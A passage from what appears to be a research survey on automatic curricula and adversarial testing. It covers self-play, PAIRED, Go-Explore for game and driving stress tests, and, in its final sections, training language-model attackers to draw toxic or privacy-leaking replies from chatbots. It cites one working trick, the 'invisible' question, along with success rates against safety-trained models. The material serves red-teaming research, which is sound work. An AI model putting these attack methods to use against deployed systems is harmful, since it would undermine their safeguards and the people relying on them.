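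### Asymmetric self-play: setting a task by doing it

A goal generator can propose impossible goals, such as positions inside a wall. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by having the teacher carry out each task first. The teacher, Alice, and the student, Bob, are two policies that control the same agent in turn. Alice acts and then stops. In environments that can be reset, Bob starts from the same state as Alice and must reach the state where she stopped. In environments where actions can be undone, Bob must instead return to where Alice began.

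If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards, apart from a scaling factor, are

Alice: max(0, t_B − t_A)  Bob: −t_B.

When Bob fails, t_B is all the time left in the episode. In an 80-step episode, if Alice sets a task in 10 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 70 and Alice earns 60. If the task takes her 30 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 50 and she earns only 20. She earns nothing for a task that Bob finishes as quickly as she does. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob cannot yet complete.

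In a small maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice at first changed nothing, then set tasks that involved one object, then two, then three. When Alice acted at random instead, her tasks never involved more than one object, and Bob learned much more slowly. On a swimming task with a simulated worm, self-play earned reward sooner than two leading exploration methods but ended at about the same level as one of them. These comparisons count the episodes spent on the final task but not those spent on self-play. When Florensa and colleagues adapted the method to their ant tasks, it learned more slowly than Goal GAN, even without counting the attempts used to train Alice.

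Alice can also settle on a narrow set of tasks. The reward is an average over the tasks Alice sets, so Alice can maximize it by repeating whichever one is hardest for Bob. In the swimming experiment, Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues proved that, in simple environments, Bob learns the fastest route between any two states once neither policy can improve. But they noted the guarantee fails when training changes the policies only in small steps, as it does in practice. They suggested training several Alices and penalizing them for behaving alike, but did not test the idea.

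*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm. Alice moved objects around a table, and Bob had to recreate the arrangement from the same starting position. Alice earned 5 points if Bob failed and 1 for any valid goal, and lost 3 for leaving objects outside the permitted area. The researchers then tested Bob on tasks they had designed themselves and never used as training goals, including picking up and stacking blocks. Bob learned all the block tasks. Policies trained directly on those tasks with hand-designed curricula never learned to pick up or stack blocks.

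Alice's choice of goals was not enough by itself to produce this result. Whenever Bob failed, training also taught Bob to imitate what Alice had done. Without this imitation, Bob could not do any of the test tasks, whereas one of the hand-designed curricula had at least taught the arm to push and flip a single block. The comparison therefore does not show whether Alice's goals were better than hand-chosen goals with demonstrations.

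Setting tasks by doing them has another drawback in adversarial testing. Alice must cause a failure before she can ask Bob to cause it, so the tester already has that failure on record. Training Bob can still make the failure easier to reproduce, or carry over to related failures.

### PAIRED: rewarding the gap between two students

A teacher can also design the whole environment. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), a teacher builds mazes by placing the student, the exit and then the walls, one object at a time. Each layout is called a level. Random levels rarely contain anything like a corridor, and a teacher rewarded whenever the student fails can wall off the exit.

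Their method, PAIRED, adds a second student, the antagonist, which trains on the same levels as the first, the protagonist. The teacher's reward is

antagonist's return − protagonist's return.

This gap estimates regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the protagonist's return. If success gives a return of 1 and failure 0, the gap is 0 both on a level with no way out (0 − 0) and on a level that both students solve (1 − 1). The teacher gets a reward of 1 only when the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails. If faster solutions also get higher returns, the largest gap comes from the easiest level that the protagonist cannot solve. In practice, PAIRED has both students attempt the same level several times, then subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best.

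As training went on, the teacher built mazes with longer solvable routes. The researchers then tested the students on human-designed mazes. On one, called Labyrinth, PAIRED students succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for students whose teacher was rewarded for their failures and 0% for students trained on random levels. On a harder one, called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

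PAIRED is also closer to adversarial testing than the other two methods. If the protagonist is the target, the teacher is an attacker searching for environments in which the protagonist fails, and the antagonist shows that the failure was avoidable. A driving test could use a second driving policy to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. The attacker would get no reward for a failure that both policies share, however serious.

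*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) documents two ways in which PAIRED fails. In the first, which resembles mode collapse, the teacher often settles on a narrow range of designs because it gets so little feedback. It must choose more than 169 settings for a maze and receives no reward until both students have tried it. In the second, observed in a car-racing simulator, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never recovered. The teacher could then maximize the gap between them with very simple tracks that only the antagonist could drive. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not complete a plain round track.

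To counter the first problem, they rewarded the teacher and both students for randomness in their choices. For the second, they trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, much as Bob imitates Alice. They also tried replacing the trained teacher with one that randomly edits levels and keeps those with a large gap. With these changes, PAIRED matched or exceeded the best competing methods in mazes and car racing.

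Any teacher that adapts may introduce some instability. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that the teacher learns from the student's behaviour and also chooses what the student practises. Each update to the teacher therefore changes the mix of levels the student trains on, in addition to the changes caused by the student's own learning.

### Measuring difficulty without a trained teacher

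Because trained teachers were hard to stabilize, many researchers instead selected from randomly generated levels. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random, scores them and replays those with high scores. ACCEL also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels. Both are meant to favour levels with high regret, but calculating true regret requires the best possible policy for every level, so they estimate it using the student's predictions. One common estimate compares the student's best result on a level with the result it predicts, and another measures how often and by how much its results exceed its predictions.

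In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether these estimates identify useful levels. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from those the student never solved to those it always solved. The first estimate did not correlate with how much the student could learn from a level, and correlated slightly with the student's success rate. The second was only a little better. As a result, students spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the estimates fail because they rely on the student's predictions, and a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings cannot predict its results well.

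They proposed scoring each level by

p(1 − p),

where p is the student's success rate. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so it is highest when the result is least predictable. Their method, Sampling For Learnability, typically draws 5,000 random levels, runs the current policy on each and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half the training levels come from this set and half are new random levels. Then the process repeats.

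This simple procedure did better than random levels, PLR and ACCEL in navigation with one robot and with several. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success over 10,000 random solvable levels, and the procedure's advantage appeared only on the levels where each method did worst. The same was true in a standard maze environment, where most methods did about equally well on hand-designed levels. On a fourth set of tasks, which had changing rules, the procedure outperformed PLR and random levels. None of these other methods trains a network to design levels, so the results do not show how the procedure compares with the improved version of PAIRED. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling may fail when the space of possible levels is so large that few random ones are valid.

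Regret may still be a good guide. When Rutherford and colleagues allowed only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is then close to true regret, the results matched those of their own method. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts their score, p(1 − p). *TRACED* (2025) refines the regret estimate by adding the student's errors in predicting what will happen next, and gives priority to levels where practice seems to help with other levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) returns to a trained level generator, with more frequent rewards and a new regret estimate. The combination consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments, where choosing among random levels is likely to be hardest. In other recent systems, language models write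 the tasks.

### Training value and testing value

Every method here steers the student towards goals it sometimes reaches, which can conflict with what a tester needs. A failure that the attacker produces half the time is a useful training goal, but the tester will see it within a few attempts and may care far more about a severe failure that the attacker almost never produces.

The earlier formula for the expected number of failure types found quantifies the conflict. After n attempts at a type, one more adds p(1 − p)^n to that number, where p is now the attacker's success rate for that type. When n = 1, this gain equals the training score. The gain is largest for types with p = 1/(n + 1), so larger test budgets favour rarer failures. The table compares the training score with the gain from the last of 100 planned attempts.

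| Success rate p | Training score p(1 − p) | Gain from the 100th attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0037 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | effectively 0 |

The training score is about 25 times as high for the 50% failure as for the 1% failure, and no higher for the 1% failure than for one that the attacker produces almost every time. By the hundredth attempt, the tester has something left to gain only from the 1% failure. These gains count every failure type equally, and weighting types by the harm they cause could widen the difference.

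The conflict is less severe if the attacker improves. Florensa and colleagues assume that a policy trained on some goals will occasionally reach others nearby. If so, practising a common failure may raise the success rate for a similar but rarer one from 1% to 10%, and the curriculum would then start to favour it. Practice on easier failures would not help with a rare failure that resembles none of them.

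A curriculum may also miss rare failures. With a success rate of 1%, four attempts all fail 96% of the time, and the estimated score is then zero. It takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one success. A score of 1 − p rewards rarity directly, but it gives impossible goals the highest score. When Rutherford and colleagues used this score without first removing unsolvable levels, it performed poorly for that reason. They could check whether a maze had a route to the exit, but a tester usually cannot check whether a failure that has never occurred is possible.

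One solution is to use different rules for training and testing, as Rutherford and colleagues did. They trained on levels with a high p(1 − p) but judged each student on the small percentage of solvable levels where it did worst. To find those levels, they ran each student ten times on each of 10,000 levels, then ran it again on the worst ones and reported only the second set of results. The second set is necessary because a student can do badly on some levels by chance. If a student had a true success rate of 50% on all 10,000 levels, it would fail all ten runs on about ten of them. A tester who ranks failure types by how often they appeared in a first round of attacks needs a second round for the same reason.

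## Game worlds and driving simulators: searching from places already reached

A curriculum favours goals that a student sometimes reaches. A tester who wants to discover new states can use a simpler method and return to a place that earlier runs seldom visited, then search from there. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an algorithm that does this. Its developers tried it on difficult Atari games, and testers have since used it to look for holes in large game maps and for collisions in a driving simulator.

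### How Go-Explore works

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attribute the failures of earlier exploration methods to two problems. In detachment, an algorithm loses track of a promising place, for example because training on one corridor overwrites what the agent had learned about how to reach another. In derailment, the random actions an agent takes to explore also stop it from getting back to a promising place. If a route takes 100 steps and any random action ruins it, an agent that acts at random 5% of the time completes the route in about 0.6% of its attempts.

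Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of states, each with the actions that led there. The archive begins with only the starting state and grows as the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive, favouring those that earlier rounds seldom visited.
2. Return to that state without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, for example with 100 random actions.
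4. Assign every state encountered to a cell, which is a group of similar states.
5. Store each state whose cell is new. If the cell is already in the archive, keep whichever route is shorter or scores higher.

In most of the experiments, the chance of choosing a cell is proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier exploration rounds that reached it. A cell reached in 3 rounds has a weight of 0.5, and one reached in 99 rounds has a weight of 0.1.

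The proposer chooses a state from the archive, and the achiever returns to it. The rule that assigns states to cells acts as the judge, because it determines whether the agent has arrived. If the simulator can save and restore its state, the program loads the chosen state, so the achiever needs no training and always reaches its goal. The tester has already seen every state in the archive, so returning to one is useful only as a starting point for exploration that may find something new.

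A row of ten rooms illustrates the value of the archive. Suppose each round of exploration from one room has a 10% chance of finding the next. An agent that always starts in the first room must succeed nine times in a row to reach the last, which happens once in a billion attempts. If the algorithm stores each room it finds and picks its starting room at random, it needs 450 rounds on average. If it always picks the newest room, it needs 90. Most of the improvement comes from being able to return to stored rooms, and picking the newest room makes the search five times as fast as picking at random.

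Go-Explore beat both the average human score and the best previous result on eleven Atari games that had been hard for learning algorithms, except in one game where the previous best was already the maximum. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by room and position, the algorithm discovered all 255 rooms of Pitfall, one of the eleven games.

They also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to place an object on one of four shelves, with a reward only for success. It found a way to reach every shelf within 20 million frames. For comparison, they trained an agent with a bonus for entering rarely visited cells. After a billion frames, that agent had entered only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore found and had never earned the reward. Both methods used the same cells, so the definition of a cell can't explain the difference. But only Go-Explore had an archive and could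 restore the simulator, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

### Returning with a goal-conditioned policy

Some environments cannot restore an earlier state, so Ecoffet and colleagues built a second version that trains a goal-conditioned policy to return to that state. Giving the policy a distant cell as its goal worked badly in early tests, so the algorithm gives it the cells along the stored route one at a time. The policy earns 1 point for reaching each cell and 3 for the last. It may take shortcuts, because reaching any of the next ten cells on the route counts.

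The same policy can also explore. Once it has returned the agent to a cell, the algorithm can give it further goals, such as a neighbouring cell that is not yet in the archive. To test whether this helps, the researchers had the algorithm choose at random, after each return, between exploring with the policy and exploring with random actions, so both methods started from similar places equally often. In both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the policy discovered about four times as many cells as random actions. There was no difference at the start of training, when the policy had learned nothing.

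This is good evidence that a trained achiever widens coverage, since the two methods shared an archive and differed only in how they explored after returning. The experiment did not compare ways of choosing goals. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) points out that Go-Explore has no general method for choosing them and relies on visit counts designed for each task.

### Reachability in large game maps

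Game developers need to know which places players can reach. An obstacle may cut off an area that should be open, or a gap in a wall may let players fall out of the world. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, searched for both kinds of bug on three test maps.

In a game, the tester already knows most of the places to cover, because games usually contain a navigation mesh, a network of polygons that marks where computer-controlled characters can walk. Lu and colleagues sampled points from this mesh as goals and counted a goal as reached when an agent came within a metre of it. Coverage is the share of goals reached. If no agent reaches a goal, something may be blocking the way by mistake. If an agent gets more than 3 metres from the mesh, it may have found a place that players should not be able to enter.

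Sixteen agents explored each map at once and shared an archive of positions. Every 128 steps, the program moved them to saved positions, from which they took random actions. The two baselines were random actions without the archive and random network distillation (RND), a form of curiosity-driven learning. RND trains one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network and rewards the agent for reaching states where the prediction is poor, which are usually unfamiliar.

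On a map about 100 metres across, Go-Explore consistently found the two bugs the researchers had planted, in runs of about 30 minutes. On a 1.5 by 1.5 kilometre city map, it covered the mesh in 10 hours on one machine, while the other two methods made little progress. It also found places where an agent could escape from the city.

A further experiment on the city map tested the parts separately. Starting from saved positions chosen uniformly at random worked far better than always starting from the beginning, and favouring seldom visited positions worked better still. As in the row of ten rooms, the gain came mainly from returning and partly from the choice of where to return. Combining these restarts with RND helped early on, but random actions overtook it, so learned curiosity added nothing in the end. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*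 (2021) had used a bonus for rarely visited positions. According to Lu and colleagues, that method covered a map of 500 by 500 metres, but it also restarted agents from seldom visited places, so curiosity may not account for all of that coverage.

Lu and colleagues also compared two rules for choosing where to restart. Restarting near goals that no agent had reached covered the city's mesh fastest, but it found far fewer distinct positions than restarting from rarely visited places. Focusing on a list of known goals drew the search away from positions not on the list, including those off the mesh where unexpected bugs appear. It can also lead to restarting near an unreachable goal indefinitely, so Lu and colleagues suggest combining the two rules.

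### Adaptive stress testing

Nobody has mapped the ways a car can crash as a navigation mesh maps a game world. Adaptive stress testing looks only for how the system being tested is most likely to fail. It was applied early on to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to maritime systems.

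The attacker controls disturbances in a simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in a car's sensors. Let E be the set of failure states and P(a_t | s_t) the probability that disturbance a_t would occur naturally in state s_t. At each step, the attacker receives

- 0 if the simulation has reached a state in E,
- log P(a_t | s_t) if it has not and time remains,
- a very large penalty if time runs out without a failure.

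Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the attacker gets the most reward from the failure with the most probable sequence of disturbances. For example, a crash that needs three disturbances with probability 0.1 each carries a penalty of 3 × 2.3 = 6.9. A crash that needs one disturbance with probability 0.01 carries a penalty of only 4.6, so it should give the attacker more reward. An attacker that finds the most likely crash and then repeats it has done what the tester asked, although the same behavior would be mode collapse in a search for many kinds of failure.

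This reward makes failures hard to find. The large penalty comes only at the end, and until then the attacker loses least by choosing ordinary disturbances, which seldom cause a crash. Testers often add a reward for bringing the car and the pedestrian closer together, but many systems have no such measure of closeness to failure.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested whether Go-Explore could work without domain heuristics. In their simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian crosses. The attacker sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. They compared Go-Explore with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural-network policy, and with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences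 and extends branches that look promising or have seldom been tried.

| Scenario | Distance reward | Pedestrian's start | Steps | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 4 m from lane centre | 50 | Likeliest crash | Crash | Crash |
| Medium | No | 6 m from lane centre | 50 | No crash | Likeliest crash | Crash |
| Hard | No | 6 m from lane centre | 100 | No crash | No crash | Crash |

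The easy and medium scenarios differ in both the distance reward and the pedestrian's starting position, so either could explain why deep reinforcement learning failed on the medium one. The medium and hard scenarios are easier to compare. Both cover the same five seconds from the same starting position, but the hard one has twice as many steps. Tree search failed on the longer sequence, while Go-Explore did about as well as it had on the medium scenario.

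In every scenario where another method also found crashes, Go-Explore's crashes were less likely than those of the best competing method. To improve them, Koren and Kochenderfer used the backward algorithm, which trains a policy from the last moments of a known crash and then gradually moves the starting point back to the beginning. This produced more likely crashes for every method, although it also used batches of simulated experience ten times as large. On the easy scenario, the crashes from tree search and deep reinforcement learning were still more likely than Go-Explore's.

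The study compares complete search methods, so it does not show how much Go-Explore's rule for choosing states contributed. It also measures only the likelihood of the best crash, not how many different kinds of crash each method found.

### Resets and the definition of similar states

All of these searches need a way to return to an earlier state. Loading a saved state takes the least computation. Koren and Kochenderfer treated the simulator as a closed box and instead replayed the stored actions from the beginning. This works only if the same actions always lead to the same result. In their task, the sensor errors are among the attacker's actions, so replaying the actions reproduces the errors too. When outcomes depend on chance, a stored route may have succeeded by luck, and a trained policy is safer because it can react to what happens. The policy must travel the whole route each time,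 but Ecoffet and colleagues found that theirs discovered about twice as many cells on the way back as random actions did after arrival.

The searches also need a useful definition of similar states. The archive fills with near-duplicates if every video frame is its own cell, and exploration stops if all frames share one cell, because nothing counts as new. For Atari, Ecoffet and colleagues shrank each frame to a coarse grey image and had the program adjust the coarseness, favouring settings that spread recent frames evenly over a suitable number of cells. In Montezuma's Revenge, the final policies scored about 44,000 points with these image cells and 1.7 million with cells based on position, level and keys held. Part of that gain came from a better rule for choosing cells, which the position-based cells made possible.

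A poor definition of a cell can hide failures. The game maps' archive stores only positions, so a bug that appears only when a player carries a certain object would not count as new. In the crosswalk task, a cell consists of the step number and a rounded version of the latest action, so a pedestrian in the road and one still on the pavement share a cell if they make the same movement at the same step. The number of cells would therefore be a poor measure of how many dangerous situations the search had covered. Attackers that keep archives of prompts for language models must also decide which prompts count as alike.

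### GOOSE: a goal for each scenario

A tester who can describe the desired crash does not need an archive. *GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024) trained a goal-conditioned policy to produce dangerous traffic scenarios on request. Each goal is a list of numbers, some of which are values to reach, such as a distance of 0 metres between two cars, and others limits to stay within. One goal is a collision in which the hostile car never accelerates or brakes harder than 8 m/s² or steers by more than 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees). These limits rule out driving that would make the test unrealistic.

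The policy adjusts a curve that describes the hostile car's whole path, rather than driving the car moment by moment. It then runs the 10-second simulation, observes how the target responded and adjusts the curve again, up to 200 times. The researchers used three scenarios based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping. In these, the hostile car brakes in front of the target, cuts in ahead of it, or leaves the lane late and exposes another car in front. The target was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. It controls only speed, so it can't steer to avoid a collision.

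GOOSE, which uses hindsight relabelling, learned all three tasks quickly. The same kind of learning algorithm without relabelling succeeded in only some runs and learned more slowly, and an older algorithm failed on all three. These comparisons mainly show that relabelling helps when rewards are rare.

GOOSE's results do not show that goals widen coverage. Ransiek and colleagues measured only how often the policy reached its goal during training, then illustrated one crash for each scenario. In that demonstration, each scenario had a single fixed goal, and only the starting positions varied. *Controllable Latent Diffusion for Traffic Simulation* (2025) argues that generators based on reinforcement learning, including goal-conditioned ones, tend to produce a limited variety of scenarios. GOOSE's results cannot settle this, because Ransiek and colleagues neither counted distinct crashes nor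 varied the goal while keeping the starting position fixed.

### Requesting a particular kind of collision

Several generators from 2025 and 2026 separate the choice of collision from the driving that causes it. Most replace reinforcement learning with models trained on recorded traffic, which turn random noise into a plausible path through a series of small corrections. Dangerous manoeuvres are rare in these recordings, so a vague request tends to produce ordinary driving. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) reports tests in which an older model without detailed guidance often drove harmlessly ahead when it should have overtaken the target and braked sharply.

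*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the proposer and the achiever separately. Its proposer is a formula that picks a vehicle and one of four collision types, based on how close the vehicle is, how well its position suits each type and whether the road layout allows that type. The achiever is a traffic model that adjusts the path after every correction so that it meets the requirements for the chosen type. The unmodified traffic model caused collisions in 8.2% of scenes. Nudging it towards the target raised this to 10.2%, and enforcing the requirements raised it to 46.4%.

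To test the proposer, Li and colleagues kept the achiever but replaced the formula with one fixed request. The table gives their results, and its last column is the product of the first two. Evenness measures how equally the impacts were spread over the front, rear and sides of the target, with a maximum of 1.

| Request | Scenes with a collision | Collisions of the requested type | Evenness | Scenes with the requested collision |
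|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rear-end | 30.2% | 70.7% | 0.96 | 21% |
| Always head-on | 27.7% | 16.4% | 0.72 | 5% |
| Always side | 31.4% | 14.5% | 0.64 | 5% |
| Always cut-in | 40.0% | 4.6% | 0.79 | 2% |
| Chosen by formula | 46.4% | 84.3% | 0.89 | 39% |

Choosing a goal to suit the scene clearly increased both success and adherence. But the adherence score is higher because the formula requests whatever is easy in that scene, and the other rows show that the achiever seldom produces three of the four types when they are requested. The effect on variety is less clear, since always requesting a rear-end collision spread the impacts more evenly. Evenness is also a weak measure of coverage, since a competing method scored 0.97 while causing collisions in only 4.0% of scenes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate crashes the target could have avoided from unavoidable ones,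 a distinction that PAIRED's second student was meant to provide.

*CrashDiffuser* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the tester choose whether the hostile car should hit the target's front, side or rear. To guide the car toward that goal, a vision-language model issues a new instruction every second about speed, turning and the stage of the collision, and a second model turns each instruction into a path. In 208 test scenes, the system caused a collision within three attempts 68% of the time, but hit the requested part only 40% of the time.

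The guides mattered less than this design suggests. In an experiment where the target did not react, removing the instructions reduced the collision rate from 88.9% to 62.2%. Replacing them with mismatched instructions reduced it only to 88.2% or 86.7%, depending on how the researchers shuffled them. Hits on the requested part also fell much less with shuffled instructions than with none. Much of the drop without instructions may therefore have come from running the path model without an input it had been trained with.

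A request is harder to fulfil when the target reacts. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a high-level model to choose the type of collision, the car that should cause it and up to two cars to restrict the target's escape. Its attacks succeeded 92.6% of the time against a target that replayed a recorded path, but less often against targets that reacted. Using feedback from failed attempts recovered some of that loss, adding between 7 and 14 percentage points.

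Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on adherence by starting from the same scene twice and changing only the requested point of impact. When the target replayed a recorded path, the system fulfilled both a head request and a side request in 42.9% of 35 scenes. When the target reacted, the system fulfilled both in only 7.7%. A cautious target often brakes or stops as the hostile car approaches from the front, which turns the intended head-on impact into a side impact.

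## Language-model attackers trained without explicit goals

A tester who asks an attacker to cause a side-impact crash can check whether it did. The first language-model attackers trained by reinforcement learning were given no such goal, only a score for how harmful the target's reply was. Choosing goals separately is worthwhile only if it finds more than these attackers and their later, improved versions do.

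### The 2022 attacker

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had a language model write questions for a chatbot built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. A classifier then estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. Before it was trained for the task, the attacking model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies.

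They next trained the attacker to imitate the questions that had worked, then improved it by reinforcement learning. Apart from scaling, the training maximizes

E[R(y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here R(y) is the reward for the target's reply y, which rises with the classifier's estimate. The second term penalizes the attacker π for drifting from a reference model π_ref, which is the attacker before reinforcement learning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the prompts x that the attacker writes. The penalty keeps the prompts close to natural language and discourages repetition, but it may be too weak to prevent repetition. If the attacker always writes the same prompt, and the reference model would write that prompt once in a million times, D_KL is about 13.8. With β = 0.01, the penalty is then only 0.14, which is small if a successful attack gets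 a reward of 1.

With the weakest penalty Perez and colleagues tried, more than 40% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, which usually worked. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human testers, though less effective than the repetitive ones.

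Perez and colleagues also found other kinds of failure, but they did this by setting the goals themselves, not by reinforcement learning. They changed the judge to detect leaked training data, and changed the prompt to elicit contact details. A prompt for questions about phone numbers yielded 100,000 questions, and 3,206 of the replies contained a phone number.

### Why a single score leads to mode collapse

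The average reward is the sum of each prompt's probability times its reward. If one prompt has the highest reward, the attacker maximizes this sum by writing that prompt every time. If several prompts tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them gives the same average, so the attacker doesn't increase its reward by keeping them all.

Training also tends to break such ties. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified learner that chooses directly among outcomes. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its reward minus the current average reward, then log(p_i/p_j) changes at the rate

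p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Each outcome's push is multiplied by its own probability, because the learner updates more often on outcomes it produces more often. Suppose an attacker writes prompt A 40% of the time, prompt B 10% of the time and a useless prompt the other 50%. A and B always succeed. The average reward is 0.5, so a is 0.5 for both, but A's push is 0.2 and B's is 0.05. If we follow the equation until the success rate reaches 99%, A goes from 4 times as likely as B to about 30 times as likely, although the two prompts are equally good.

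Sinha and colleagues remove this feedback by dividing each reward by the current frequency of its outcome, so A and B would end up equally common. They tested the correction on grid worlds, reasoning problems and molecule design, but not on attacks. To use it there, someone would first have to decide which prompts count as the same outcome, just as Go-Explore needs a definition of a cell.

### Rewarding novelty

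*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) keeps the objective above and adds three terms. An entropy bonus, −λ log π(x), rewards the attacker for writing prompts it was unlikely to write. The other two terms are novelty rewards. One falls as a prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, as measured by Self-BLEU, and the other falls as the prompt's text embedding gets closer to theirs. Since both compare each prompt with everything the attacker has written during training, a successful prompt receives less reward each time the attacker repeats it.

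The attacker was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. One target, also GPT-2, continued film reviews, and two others, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, followed instructions. The baselines were ordinary reinforcement learning, a version that rewarded variety in the target's replies, and two prompting methods that involved no training. On film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker drew toxic replies about as often as the other trained attackers, but with more varied prompts. On the instruction-following targets, it drew toxic replies more often and its prompts were more varied. The entropy bonus alone made the prompts only slightly more varied, and making sampling more random helped less than rewarding novelty.

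However, Hong and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, the same quantities they had rewarded, and an attacker can improve both by rewording one request. They also scored every prompt written during training rather than a fresh sample from the finished attacker. An attacker that switched from one trick to another during training would look varied over its whole history even if it repeated itself at any given moment.

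The toxicity classifier used to judge replies was also unreliable. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic replies, the attacker found 196 prompts that the classifier counted as successes. In one printed example, the model politely replies that a question about a cook's life makes no sense, and the classifier rates the reply 88% likely to be toxic. The other examples in the main text are similarly odd but harmless. Some of the 196 successes were therefore classifier errors, and a novelty reward encourages an attacker to find more of these errors as much as it encourages finding real failures.

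Later studies had trouble making novelty rewards work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that a diversity reward sometimes helped but made training less stable, and some runs collapsed.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, changed what the attacker aims for. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt with half the reward of another should appear half as often instead of disappearing. Their reward is approximately

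R(x) = (harm score)^(1/β) · π_ref(x)^(1/γ),

where the second factor favours natural language. The constants β and γ set how sharply the reward distinguishes good prompts from slightly worse ones. Unlike the penalty weight above, a smaller β here makes the harm score count for more.

The table shows how often an ideally trained attacker would write each of three equally natural prompts with harm scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

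| Training aim | Prompt A (0.9) | Prompt B (0.8) | Prompt C (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Match the reward, β = 1 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Match the reward, β = 0.1 | 76% | 24% | about 0% |
| Match the reward, β = 0.01 | about 100% | about 0% | about 0% |

To reach these proportions, training minimizes the loss

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

where Z is a learned estimate of the sum of all rewards. With β = 1, Z should be 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8. If the attacker writes A 90% of the time, Z · π(A) is 1.62, which exceeds A's reward of 0.9. The loss therefore pushes A's probability down, even though A is the best prompt. It reaches zero when A's share is 50%.

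The bottom row shows that a GFlowNet can still concentrate on one prompt. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best policy under the penalized objective of 2022 gives each prompt a probability proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(R/β). This also spreads probability over several prompts, so that objective need not collapse completely. Part of the practical advantage of GFlowNets is that they can train on stored prompts from earlier versions of the attacker, which makes the attacker less likely to forget a discovery. The usual reinforcement-learning algorithms need fresh prompts from the current version.

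Lee and colleagues attacked GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7b, Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GFlowNet training alone worked on the first two but much less well on the three with safety training, where successful prompts are rarer. They therefore added a second stage, which collects the successful prompts from the first stage and trains a fresh copy of the original attacker to imitate them all equally.

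Against Gemma-2b-it, ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time, but its prompts were nearly identical and never worked on nine of ten other models. The attacker with novelty rewards never succeeded. The GFlowNet succeeded 12% of the time alone and 85% after the second stage, and its prompts then worked on the ten other models between 23% and 77% of the time. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the two-stage attacker succeeded 63% of the time, with an average embedding distance of 0.68. The novelty attacker had a higher average distance, 0.85, but never succeeded.

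### More clusters of successful prompts

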